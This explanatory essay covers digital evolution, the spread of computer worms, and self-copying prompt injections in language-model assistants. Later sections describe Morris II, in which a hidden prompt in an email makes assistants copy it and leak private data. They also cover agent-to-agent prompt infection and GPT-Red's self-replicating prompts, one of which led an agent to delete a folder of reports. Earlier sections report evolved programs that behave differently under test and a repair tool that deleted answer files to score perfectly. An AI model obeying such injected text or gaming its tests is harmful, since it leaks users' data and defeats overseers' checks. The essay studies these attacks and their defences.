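*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how evolution could produce an ability that needs many parts working together. The ability was EQU, a logic function that compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU needs at least five NANDs, coordinated with other instructions that fetch,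 move and output the strings. The shortest EQU program the team wrote has 19 instructions, and it can't copy itself.

Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could reproduce but not compute. The team rewarded nine functions. Performing one multiplied a program's processor time, by 2 for the simplest functions and by 32 for EQU, and repeating it earned nothing more. Each run lasted about 16,000 generations at the ancestor's pace. The team then changed the rewards:

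| Functions that earned processor time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and most of the others, with one or two left out | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they produced more programs, 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million when every function was rewarded. Selection did not preserve the simpler functions when they brought no reward, so there was nothing to build EQU from. No particular simple function was essential, since some populations evolved EQU whichever one or two the team left unrewarded.

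The team also traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step from the ancestor, in a program of 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of those instructions eliminated EQU. Of the 111 steps, 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The step immediately before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform the NAND function and more than halved its expected reproduction. But when the team reversed that step in the first EQU program, the program could no longer perform EQU. The harmful mutation survived only because the next one came so quickly.

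A sceptic could object that the experimenters biased the experiment by rewarding intermediate stages. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. That is a good answer about biology. For software that might evolve unplanned, however, the result means that copying, variation and a large final reward may not be enough unless something in the environment also favours partial solutions.

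### Programs that behaved differently under test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate Avida study in which Ofria examined how programs evolve to tolerate mutation. Programs that performed rewarded tasks reproduced faster, which confused the results. To prevent these gains, Ofria set the system to pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's reproduction rate in an isolated test environment. If the mutant reproduced faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

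Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Programs had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those numbers and to reproduce quickly when they received others. They passed the test because they appeared not to reproduce.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but reproduction rates still rose because programs had evolved that performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time, depending on the random inputs. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. The system tested only new mutants, so a program that passed once could hand its advantage to unmutated descendants without another test. He solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent in the normal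 environment and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

Selecting programs by a test favours whatever passes it. If test conditions differ detectably from normal ones, a variant that responds to the difference can spread, even though no program represents that it is being tested. Breeding programs for a purpose can go wrong in a similar way. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, which evolves repairs to faulty software and scores each candidate by its test results. In one experiment, a candidate deleted the files containing the correct answers, and it and all its peers then received perfect scores.

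Ofria's case doesn't show how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions to a call for surprising stories, so experiments in which the tests worked as intended were unlikely to be included. The evasion also evolved because the programs had heritable differences and the same flawed filter acted on them for many generations. A single system tested once has no such history, so if it behaves differently during the test, something else must be the cause, such as its training. Writers who treat digital evolution as a warning about AI need to show that the same conditions apply.

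### How accurate copying must be

Evolution needs copying errors, but too many of them destroy what selection has built. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* credits the chemist Manfred Eigen with describing the limit in 1971. Suppose a favoured program makes s copies for every one that a mutant makes, and each of its copies is free of errors with probability Q. Suppose too that mutants never change back. For every copy a mutant makes, the favoured program then makes sQ correct copies of itself. It persists only if

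sQ > 1

*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) defines the error threshold as the point where the two types replace themselves at equal rates, which here means sQ = 1. For a program with L instructions, each miscopied with probability u, Q = (1 − u)^L.

In the 2003 Avida experiment, the rate of substitution errors was u = 0.0025 per instruction copied. At that rate, the probability of copying a program of 50 instructions, all of which matter, without a substitution is Q = 0.9975⁵⁰, or 0.882. If the best program has a 20% advantage, then s = 1.2 and sQ = 1.06. The program persists because sQ is greater than 1, but its share of the population settles at (sQ − 1)/(s − 1), or only about 29%.

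If the program grows to 100 instructions with the same advantage, Q falls to 0.779 and sQ to 0.93, and the program disappears, although each correct copy still reproduces faster than any mutant. At this advantage and error rate, the length limit is 72 instructions. If the favoured program reproduced twice as fast as the mutants (s = 2), the limit would be 276.

The formula treats all mutants as equally bad, but many real mutations do no harm, so L should count only the instructions that matter. The first EQU program in the traced lineage had 35 of these, which gives Q = 0.916. A copy that lost EQU and nothing else would lose a 32-fold reward, so sQ is about 29, far above the threshold. This fits the experiment, in which EQU lasted to the end of the run once it had evolved.

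A population can survive crossing the error threshold, after which a type that reproduces more slowly but suffers less from mutation takes over. Bull and colleagues distinguish this from extinction, which occurs when no type can replace itself. Tierra's collapses look more like extinction. Ray found that the whole community often died out when mutation struck every program, or every second one, in each generation. Programs became efficient fastest at one mutation per four programs per generation, just short of the unstable range.

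For ordinary file copying, Q is practically 1, so almost any advantage can persist. A replicator that is reworded or rebuilt each time it is copied varies far more and may have much less margin above the threshold.

### Where evolution levels off

When selection in Tierra favoured short programs, they shrank from 80 instructions to between 22 and 30 within as little as 300 million steps. The 22-instruction program copied itself in 146 steps, making it 5.75 times as efficient as the ancestor. In other runs, programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions, and running them longer made no difference. Ray attributed this to each run reaching a local optimum, a design that no easily available change could improve.

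Some programs became more intricate. At the end of a run of 15 billion steps, Ray found a 36-instruction program whose copying loop moved three instructions on each pass, a technique programmers call unrolling the loop. But in *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, he called Tierra's overall gains in complexity modest. In *Evolution of Complexity*, he wrote that after a long period of rich adaptation the system "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis."

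Tierra's programs sometimes grew much longer. In runs where length brought no advantage or disadvantage, communities stayed near the ancestor's length for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, then jumped to about 400 to 800 instructions and stayed there. One run that favoured large programs produced some with more than 23,000 instructions. But length alone is a poor measure of complexity, and when Russell Standish measured the information content of Tierra's programs in 2003, he found no growth.

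In 1997 Mark Bedau and colleagues concluded that systems like Tierra lack the statistical signs of open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new adaptations without limit. They tested Evita, a related system that had no parasites. Much of Tierra's novelty came from programs exploiting one another, so their result is weaker evidence about Tierra than about Evita.

Avida's 2003 experiment rewarded programs for performing nine functions and for no other computation. In the traced lineage, programs performed all nine from step 306 onwards. After that, they could reproduce faster only by copying themselves more efficiently.

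Ray was unsure why digital evolution fell so far short of life on Earth. It had run for much less time and in much less space, but he also thought software might be a poorer medium for evolution.

### Tierra on a network

Ray tried to get past the plateau by giving the programs a larger and more varied world. *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) set out a plan to let them evolve across many connected computers. The network version ran in the background on each machine and paused whenever someone was using that machine, so the available processor time varied from machine to machine and hour to hour. Programs could collect data about other machines and send their offspring to the better ones.

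*Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) describes the program that seeded the network. The program ran as ten threads (separate streams of execution), which Ray treated as the cells of a simple animal. Two reproductive threads each copied half the program. Eight sensory threads each inspected a different machine, then compared results to choose where to send the offspring.

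Ray measured success by whether the number of cell types increased from two to three or more. It rose to three, as evolution split the sensory work into at least two tasks carried out by separate groups of threads. He called this a first indication that the network could produce the kind of complexity he wanted, but it was far from the digital Cambrian explosion the 1995 proposal had aimed for. In *Evolution of Complexity*, he acknowledged that no evolving program had ever contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information.

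In 2026, Ashford and colleagues found that Barricelli's numbers evolved for longer when different patches of their world had different rules. This supports Ray's idea that variety in the environment helps keep digital evolution going. The study did not show evolution continuing without limit, and open-ended evolution remains an unsolved problem in artificial life.

Even the networked programs never ran directly on the computers that hosted them. *Containment*, a section of the 1995 proposal, explains that they could move freely only within a virtual network and were only data to a real machine. Ray had insisted on a virtual machine from the start, most urgently because programs evolving in real machine code might become viruses or worms whose changing code made them hard to eradicate.

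Ray also suspected that real machine code might be too brittle to evolve much, because almost any random change breaks a program. The Z80 experiments by Cicala and colleagues have since weakened that argument, because replicators in a real processor's machine code improved by selection, though only as 32-byte programs inside a simulator. The worms and viruses Ray knew of in 1991 could already copy themselves on real computers, but he judged that they "fortunately" could not evolve.

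## Computer worms: self-copying software on real networks

Computer worms have tested Ray's judgement for more than three decades, on networks that nobody could pause or reset. They provide the longest record of software reproducing outside its makers' control. Spafford (1991) explains in *The Internet Worm Incident* that a worm runs independently, whereas a computer virus adds itself to another program and runs only when that program does.

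The first programs called worms ran with permission on the computers they used. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, describe software they built at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto to use computers that were idle at night. Each worm ran on several machines at once, and its parts regularly exchanged status reports. If one part stopped reporting, the others found an idle machine, sent it a request to restart and, if it accepted, copied the program to it.

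One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of machines crashed. They suspected that a copy had been corrupted while moving between machines. The copy crashed every computer that loaded it, so the worm never had enough running parts and kept trying to add more. Some of the machines were in locked rooms, but the two had built in a stop command that they could send over the network. It halted every part of the worm, but by then 100 machines around the building had crashed. They also wrote a monitoring program that could shut down any worm that grew past a set size. After the test period, their worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

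### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet. He wanted to demonstrate how poor security was on computer networks, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal against conviction. The worm entered machines through flaws in two common network programs, by guessing passwords, and through links that let a user of one machine use another without a password. Spafford found no code in the worm designed to destroy data or to halt its spread.

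Morris tried to limit the worm to one copy per machine, because extra copies would slow the machine and reveal the worm. On reaching a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already running there. An administrator could have defeated this check by making an uninfected machine falsely report a copy, so Morris programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He did not expect the extra copies to build up, because machines were typically shut down every week or two, which removed them all.

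The one-in-seven rule would have done little harm if each machine had received one check a day, since each machine would have gained about one extra copy a week. But a computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged over 225 infection attempts between midnight and 7.30 a.m., or about 30 an hour. If they had all got through, the rule would have added about four copies an hour, and each copy would have made its own infection attempts.

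Spafford, who worked from the decompiled program, describes the mechanism a little differently. When two copies met, one was supposed to quit, but only after much more password guessing. One copy in seven skipped the check and became "immortal". The check could also fail on an overloaded machine, which made further overloading more likely.

Press reports said that the worm had infected about 6,000 of the Internet's 60,000 computers. GAO (1989), the audit office of the US Congress, traced this figure to an estimate that 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were infected, which somebody then applied to the whole Internet. The worm could run on only two makes of computer, and their share of machines varied between sites. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 computers were infected. Spafford's figure of less than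 5% of machines, or fewer than 3,000, is closer to that range than to 6,000.

Programmers at universities did most of the work to stop the worm. A group at Berkeley published interim measures less than 12 hours after it appeared, and patches for all the flaws by the following evening. Meanwhile, programmers at Purdue found a simple way to block infection without changing any system software. The worm reinfected machines at Purdue on which staff had fixed only one of the two faulty programs. It was gone from most sites after two days.

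The worm also hindered its own removal. Morris asked a friend to send an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so clogged that the message took more than a day to get through. Many sites disconnected to protect themselves, which cut them off from the patches.

### The epidemic model and Slammer

The growth formula given earlier, e^((b − d)t), assumes that there is always another machine to infect. The standard epidemic model drops this assumption. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines and I the number infected so far. The copying rate, b, is now the rate at which one copy would infect others if none of them had the worm yet. As the worm spreads, a share I/N of the vulnerable machines that a copy reaches already has it, so only the remaining share, 1 − I/N, yields new infections. Leaving removal aside,

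new infections per second = bI(1 − I/N)

Starting from a single machine, the number infected after t seconds is

I(t) = N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−bt))

At first I/N is close to zero, and the number of infected machines doubles every 0.693/b seconds. When half the vulnerable machines are infected, each copy of the worm infects new machines at half its original rate. The curve then flattens as I approaches N.

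The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, which attacked Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003, shows how quickly a worm can spread. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. In a note to a security mailing list, they counted at least 75,000 victims. The worm was 376 bytes long, according to IT World Canada's *Slammer was fastest spreading worm yet*, so it fitted in a single network packet, and a copy could send packets without waiting for replies.

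A doubling time of 8.5 seconds gives b = 0.693/8.5, or 0.082 per second. Each early copy therefore infected a new machine about every 12 seconds. With N = 75,000, the model gives these figures:

| Seconds after the first infection | Infected, if doubling never slowed | Infected, in the epidemic model |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 133 | 133 |
| 90 | 1,540 | 1,510 |
| 120 | 17,800 | 14,400 |
| 150 | 205,000 | 54,900 |
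| 180 | 2.4 million | 72,700 |

In the model, 90% of the machines are infected after 165 seconds. The real outbreak may have taken longer, because the model also leaves out network congestion. After about three minutes, the copies' own traffic had filled much of the network's capacity, which slowed their growth. The size of this slowdown can be calculated from the published figures. Slammer picked addresses at random from the Internet's 4.3 billion, so for the number of copies to double every 8.5 seconds, each copy had to try about 4,700 addresses a second. At the peak, all the copies together tried 55 million a second, or roughly 730 each if nearly all 75,000 machines were infected by then. Even at that rate, the worm would have found 90% of any remaining victims in another three minutes, which is consistent with the ten-minute observation.

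Removal alone could have stopped Slammer at the start only if d had exceeded b, which would have required cleaning the average infected machine within 12 seconds, faster than any human could respond. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) had warned the year before, in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, that attackers could rapidly gain control of vast numbers of machines.

### Why worms have not evolved

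Human programmers wrote all of the more than 700,000 new malicious programs created in 2007, as far as Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) knew when they wrote *Darwin Inside the Machines*. Worms and viruses nonetheless seem to be good candidates for natural selection, because they reproduce in large numbers and security software deletes the ones it recognises.

One reason is that near-perfect file copying leaves selection few differences to act on. Another is that mutations usually break ordinary machine code, as Ray suspected. In artificial-life systems such as Avida, several per cent to several tens of per cent of mutations leave the program working. Iliopoulos and colleagues estimate the share for ordinary PC machine code at fractions of one per cent.

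That gap widens with every further mutation. Suppose that one random change in 200 leaves a worm working, while three in ten leave an Avida program working. The chance that three successive changes are all harmless is then one in 8 million for the worm and one in 37 for the Avida program. Useful mutations are rare, and a lineage often has to pass through several neutral ones to reach them. Iliopoulos and colleagues say that ideally between 10% and 40% of mutations should be neutral for a population to evolve well. The corrupted Xerox worm, which crashed whatever machine it reached, fits this pattern if its makers were right that a chance alteration caused the corruption.

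Many malicious programs are designed to alter themselves. A polymorphic virus encodes its own code differently in each copy, so a scanner looking for a known sequence of bytes will miss it. This variation does not lead to open-ended evolution, because every copy decodes to the same program and behaves the same way. Once defenders can recognise that behaviour, they can catch all the copies. Offspring are also usually encoded afresh, so they do not inherit an encoding that happens to evade a scanner. The virus writer's encoding routine also fixes the range of possible encodings in advance.

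Accidents have occasionally produced virus variants that did better than the original. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a corrupted copy of the CIH virus that most scanners missed. The corruption was in a non-essential part of the code, so the virus could still reproduce and pass the change on. A fault in Microsoft Word also created thousands of variants of a macro virus, a type written in a document's scripting language. Many of them still worked because the original virus contained instructions to continue after an error, and only the one command that copied it had to stay intact. These cases meet Lewontin's conditions on a small scale. But the CIH variant only became harder to detect, and neither case produced a virus that could do something new.

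Iliopoulos and colleagues cite a laboratory population of bacteria that evolved the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations, and they think a computer virus could reach that number within weeks. The supply of machines is a bigger obstacle than time, because a fast worm may run out of them before it gets that far. Slammer needed only about 16 doublings to go from one machine to 75,000. After that, further generations depend on people cleaning machines and leaving them open to reinfection.

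Iliopoulos and colleagues argue that malware could evolve if it varied in larger pieces, such as whole working functions borrowed from the software around it. A program that changed this way would break much less often than one whose bytes changed at random. Most of the additions would do nothing, and a few might help. Under those conditions, they write, complex adaptations become "an expected result rather than an improbability", provided there are opportunities to exploit.

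That argument is theoretical, and the attempts at self-evolving malware that Iliopoulos and colleagues mention had failed. They support it with the Avida experiment of 2003, but no population in that experiment evolved the most complex function unless simpler ones were also rewarded. On a real network the most dependable reward is escape from detection, which would favour better hiding and not necessarily any new ability. Iliopoulos and colleagues also allow that evolution might mostly produce harmless forms, as it often does in biology. Still, they were right that malware lacked a source of changes that usually leave the program working. Language models can rewrite code and keep it working, so they are a possible source that did not exist when the paper was written.

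### Shai-Hulud and Kimwolf

Two recent outbreaks show how much malware still depends on people. The Shai-Hulud worm appeared in September 2025 and spread through npm, the largest public registry of JavaScript packages (ready-made code that programmers download). The security company Trend Micro traces it to a phishing email, disguised as a security alert from npm, that tricked a developer into revealing login details. From there, the worm copied itself by searching each infected computer for more login details and using them to publish infected versions of other packages those accounts could edit. The computer of anyone who installed one of these packages could then spread the worm further.

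CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, counted over 500 compromised packages in its alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). The registry handled much of the distribution, as it does for any package. This also made removal easier, because deleting a package from the registry stops all future downloads of it. TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm* reports that the compromised packages were removed and that npm tightened its publishing rules.

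A second wave began on 21 November 2025 and went undetected for three days. BeyondMachines, a security news service, gives counts from 492 to 1,000 packages and says the attackers used more than 350 package maintainers' accounts. The attackers named this wave "The Second Coming", which suggests that people released the worm again rather than that copies from September had survived the clean-up. Because stolen passwords and keys can still work after the worm is removed, BeyondMachines told affected organisations to replace all their credentials as well as delete the packages.

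Kimwolf is a botnet, a network of infected devices that operators control remotely. In January, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Kimwolf had infected more than two million devices, many of them unofficial Android boxes for streaming television. The operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic and to relay other people's traffic through household connections. CyberScoop attributes Kimwolf's rapid growth to a method the operators found for reaching devices inside home networks. Kimwolf is therefore weaker evidence about self-replication than Shai-Hulud, but it is more informative about what happens when authorities try to remove a very large population of infected devices.

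Palo Alto Networks dates the operation to August 2024, when it attacked Linux devices under the name Aisuru, and its move to Android TV boxes to about August 2025. When defenders tried to take down its control servers in December 2025, the developers responded by adding a function, and the company found the new variant on 3 February 2026. Kimwolf's programmers saw the threat and wrote the change, although the result looks like adaptation. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, compares the whole history of malware to the way one community of species replaces another, driven partly by competition and antivirus software. Palo Alto Networks describes Aisuru and Kimwolf as separate codebases run by the same operators, which suggests that much of what carried over was the operators' knowledge.

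### Cleaning, patching and takedown

Cleaning a machine without patching it leaves it vulnerable, so it can catch the same worm again. With a removal rate d, the epidemic model becomes

net growth per unit of time = bI(1 − I/N) − d × I

If b is greater than d, this reaches zero when I = N(1 − d/b). With b = 0.5 and d = 0.1 per day, infections level off at 80% of the vulnerable machines, even though people keep cleaning 10% of the infected machines each day. Patching, unlike cleaning, reduces N. For a worm that picks addresses at random, it also reduces b, since each copy takes longer to find a machine it can infect.

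Even thorough patching may leave enough machines for a worm to persist. Suppose owners had patched 99% of the machines vulnerable to Slammer, leaving 750 unpatched. On an uncongested network, each copy would infect a new machine about every 20 minutes instead of every 12 seconds. The worm would still spread among the unpatched machines unless their owners cleaned them, on average, within 20 minutes of infection. Owners who have not patched are also the least likely to notice an infection.

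The aftermath of the Morris worm partly fits this. Most sites were clean within two days, but network monitors kept recording infection attempts until early December, apparently from copies still running. More than a month after the attack, several vendors had reportedly not supplied patches for the two faulty programs. GAO added that some sites fail to install fixes even when they have them, through neglect or lack of expertise.

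A takedown targets infrastructure that all the copies depend on. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that on 19 March 2026 the US Justice Department and authorities in Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets, which together had compromised more than three million devices. The US authorities seized internet domains and virtual servers. This can cut operators off from millions of devices in a day, which no campaign to patch television boxes could match. But seizing a server does not delete the malware from an infected box or repair the weakness that let it in. Takedowns also do not always last. SecurityWeek reports that another piece of malware, SystemBC, infected 10,000 devices after surviving a takedown.

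Authorities later arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on charges of helping to run Kimwolf, according to CyberMaterial. He was awaiting extradition to the United States, and the charges are unproven. When all new versions of a piece of malware come from its developers, arresting them can stop it from adapting, even while infected devices remain. A worm that produced its own working variations would keep adapting after its developers were in custody.

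## Text that gets itself copied by chatbots and their users

Language models can reword an instruction without breaking it, which is the kind of variation that malware lacked. They also allow ordinary text to spread like a computer worm. A model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and does not reliably distinguish between them. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in an email or web page, and a model that reads the page may carry it out. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the instruction includes an order to repeat the whole passage in the reply, and another model reads that reply, the passage can spread from model to model.

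The model copies the passage, and an email program or a person delivers it. Von Neumann's machine needed one unit to follow its description and another to duplicate it, but a language model can do both in a single reading. By the standards of the earlier literature, such a text is a trivial replicator, like influenza, because it has no copying routine of its own.

Self-copying prompts can also be tiny. The one in the best-known study is roughly 500 characters long, not much longer than the Slammer worm. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier are about 280 million times larger, and any machine they are copied to needs specialised chips to run them. The prompt needs only a recipient whose assistant already runs a suitable model. But it depends completely on that model, and the company that runs it can disable every copy of the prompt by changing how the model responds.

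### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built a worm of this kind and named it Morris II. They define its central component by what a model G does with it. In the simplest case the output is the input:

G(x) → x

More usefully for an attacker, the prompt x sits somewhere inside a longer text:

G(w‖x‖y) → payload‖x

Here ‖ joins two pieces of text, w and y are whatever surrounds the prompt, and the payload is some harmful output, such as private data.

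Their main target was an email assistant that writes replies automatically. Before each reply, the assistant searches its stored emails for relevant ones and shows them to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The worm spreads like this:

1. The attacker emails Alice, and her assistant stores the message with the hidden prompt in it.
2. Bob later writes to Alice, and her assistant retrieves the infected email along with others.
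3. The model follows the hidden prompt, so the reply to Bob contains the prompt and personal details from Alice's emails.
4. Bob's assistant stores the reply and can now infect the people who write to him.

Nobody has to click on anything. Cohen and colleagues also built a version that hid the prompt in an image and made the assistant forward the message without waiting for new mail.

To avoid releasing a worm, the researchers ran everything on virtual machines on their own laptops, with an assistant they had written. In each test, they filled the assistant's email store with 49 real emails from one researcher's account and one infected email, then had it answer another real email. They varied how many stored emails the model saw before replying.

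| Model | Stored emails shown to the model | Chance that the infected email is among them | Replies that then copy the prompt and leak data | Incoming emails per new infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | 10–20 |
| Gemini Pro | 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | 2–5 |
| Gemini Pro | 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | about 10 |
| GPT-4 | 5–10 | 5–10% | 100% | 10–20 |
| GPT-4 | 15–50 | 10–100% | 30–50% | 2–5 |

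Giving the model more emails makes it more likely that the prompt is among them, but less likely that the model copies it exactly. Cohen and colleagues counted only identical copies as successes. A slightly altered prompt can still work, so the true success rates may be higher.

A later version of the study used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The conference version, Cohen's *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2025), reports that each infected assistant compromised 20 others within one to three days, or about 7 to 20 a day. If that rate held steady, infected assistants would have to be cleaned within about one to four hours on average to stop the spread, compared with 12 seconds for the Slammer worm.

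A filter could act that quickly. Cohen and colleagues built one that flags replies closely resembling the incoming text. In their tests it caught every worm message and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. A text that spreads by verbatim repetition has to appear in both the incoming text and the reply, so it is hard to hide from such a filter without making the copies less exact.

### Prompt Infection

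*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied text that spreads among agents within one application. The first agent read a poisoned email, PDF or web page, and the others worked in turn on what it passed along. The study compared a prompt that told every agent to repeat the whole prompt with one that only told the first agent to pass on a command.

When all the agents could see the whole message history, the self-repeating prompt usually did better than the simpler prompt at spreading scams, malware links and false content. Its success rate was about 14% higher with GPT-4o and roughly three times as high with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. For data theft, which required several agents to cooperate, the simpler prompt did about 8% better as the number of agents grew, probably because having to repeat the prompt gave each agent another chance to make a mistake. But when agents saw only part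 of the history, the simpler prompt rarely spread past the second agent.

GPT-4o ignored the hidden instructions more often than GPT-3.5 did, but when it followed them, it was less likely to copy the prompt incompletely. A more capable model may therefore be harder to infect but copy more accurately. Accuracy matters because a copy that loses the instruction to repeat the prompt won't be copied again.

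Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. The infection followed the S-shaped curve of the epidemic model and reached everyone in about 5 turns among 10 agents and 11 turns among 50. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important the model rated them, and the infectious prompt inflated its own rating. Without the inflated rating, agents forgot the prompt and the number infected soon fell to zero.

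Lee and Tiwari wrote this better-remembered prompt, but natural selection would favour such prompts if they arose by chance. The Morris II prompt did not evolve either. The payload's text varied from reply to reply because the model's output is partly random, but the instruction that produced it stayed the same.

### From the laboratory to real products

Researchers have since demonstrated parts of this process in deployed systems. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistant in which an instruction in an email's subject line made the assistant send information about the user's other mail to an outside address. It says attackers could use this weakness to build a worm, but does not demonstrate one. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that each existing agent worm works on only one platform, and describes an automated search for text that keeps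 working across several, even after an agent has summarised it.

In June 2026, OpenAI discovered self-copying prompts that no person had written. They came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models by sending prompts, observing the responses and trying again. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red got agents to copy its prompts into emails, files and code comments. In one case, the agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the prompt. All of this happened in simulation, and the published examples show one agent reproducing the text, not a chain of agents passing it on.

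OpenAI has since made self-reproduction an explicit goal in GPT-Red's training, so that future models learn to resist it. This suggests self-reproduction was not an explicit goal before. If so, a search for effective attacks produced self-copying without anyone asking for it, which is close to a spontaneous origin. But the search was far from random, since OpenAI built it, rewarded successful attacks, and ran it on models that already write fluent instructions.

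There was apparently no known case of a self-spreading prompt at large on the public internet by August 2026. *Compositional Threat Analysis* treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as evidence of one on public email systems. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, Miessler still wrote of it as a future event that month, and suggested that attackers may be waiting until more people let AI read their messages. The epidemic model supports the idea that the number of such people matters. If an infected assistant writes to 20 people before someone cleans it, the worm can grow only when more than one in 20 of them uses an assistant that would follow the prompt.

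### Personas that users pass on

All these prompts came from people or systems trying to attack something. A possible case without an attacker appeared among ChatGPT users in 2025. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes users who believed they had "awakened" a conscious being in their chatbot. The chatbots took on consistent characters, which Lopez calls Spiral Personas, and wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness.

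Many of the users then posted material on their persona's behalf. "Seeds" were short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. "Spores" were longer records that allowed a particular persona to continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Users also posted manifestos, many explicitly intended to enter the training data of future models. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes a Reddit user's joke, "We are being used as copy and paste bots," and reports that about 30% of cases led to a project of some kind.

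Lopez searched by hand through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She found almost nothing that fitted the pattern before January 2025, a few cases over the next few months, and a surge at the start of April. She traced nearly all the cases to ChatGPT, probably to GPT-4o. She suspects that an update on 27 March caused the surge, although around the same time OpenAI also released a feature that let ChatGPT remember past conversations. Activity declined in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days. Lopez tried a few seeds on its successor, GPT-5, and about half the time they produced a persona that fitted the pattern.

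*On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) disputes two of Lopez's claims but says that the empirical work deserves to be taken seriously.

### Copying or a common cause

Two personas may be alike because a seed from one persona's user produced the other, or because the same model gives similar people similar answers. Lopez reports that some users were upset to find their private insights in other people's posts and suspected theft, which she takes as a sign that the themes arose independently. The timing also points to a common cause, since the surge closely followed an update to one model and the decline coincided with its withdrawal. Lopez leaves open whether the recurring word "ache", which the personas used for their lack of continuity between chats, spread by copying or arose afresh each time.

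Training could be that common cause. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay about the same personas, argues that vaguely spiritual writing is plentiful in training data and holds some users' attention. A company that trained a model to maximise engagement or approval would then get more of it, even if users copied nothing from each other.

People also imitate one another for reasons of their own. A commenter on Lopez's post suggested that users who think a persona is sentient and in distress will naturally try to help it, which would be misguided altruism rather than parasitism. Lopez replied that a host's motives do not determine whether something is a parasite. They do not determine whether it is a replicator either. But the commenter is right that predicting which texts will spread requires knowing why people post them.

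Lopez's search method may exaggerate both how similar the personas are and how much they spread. She could see only users who posted publicly, so personas that encouraged posting were bound to be over-represented. She also treats certain alchemical symbols as a good sign of such a persona, and a search guided by those symbols will find cases that share them. By her figures, ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, so even 2,000 accounts would be about one in 95,000. A habit that rare could arise independently in many places.

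There is good evidence that these personas recurred and that people shared text meant to recreate them. The evidence that this sharing made the personas common is much weaker.

### What would show selection

*Persona Parasitology* argues that the replicator is the underlying pattern of information and that the persona is more like a symptom. On this view, a persona could be sincerely friendly while the text behind it spreads in a way that harms its users. The distinction also makes Lewontin's conditions easier to apply, because a text can be compared with its copies.

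Seeds vary, and some of the variation is deliberate, since Lopez says that users and their chatbots design and test them. Pasting copies a seed exactly, but the persona is inherited only if the new chatbot rebuilds it from the seed. If only half of attempts succeed, as in Lopez's small trial, each persona must lead to at least two attempts on average for seeds alone to maintain the number of personas.

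The evidence does not establish the third condition, differences in reproduction. Lopez does not measure how often people copied each seed, or whether the descendants of popular seeds were popular too. Without such counts, we cannot rule out that a seed spread widely only because the person who posted it had a large audience.

Researchers could start by building a dated archive of seeds. They could use shared mistakes to work out which seeds were copied from which, as scholars do with medieval manuscripts, and then count the copies of each version. To show selection, they would need to find a version that is copied more than others even when different people post it to similar audiences, and whose copies inherit that advantage. They would also need to know how often the same model produces a Spiral Persona for users who have never seen a seed.

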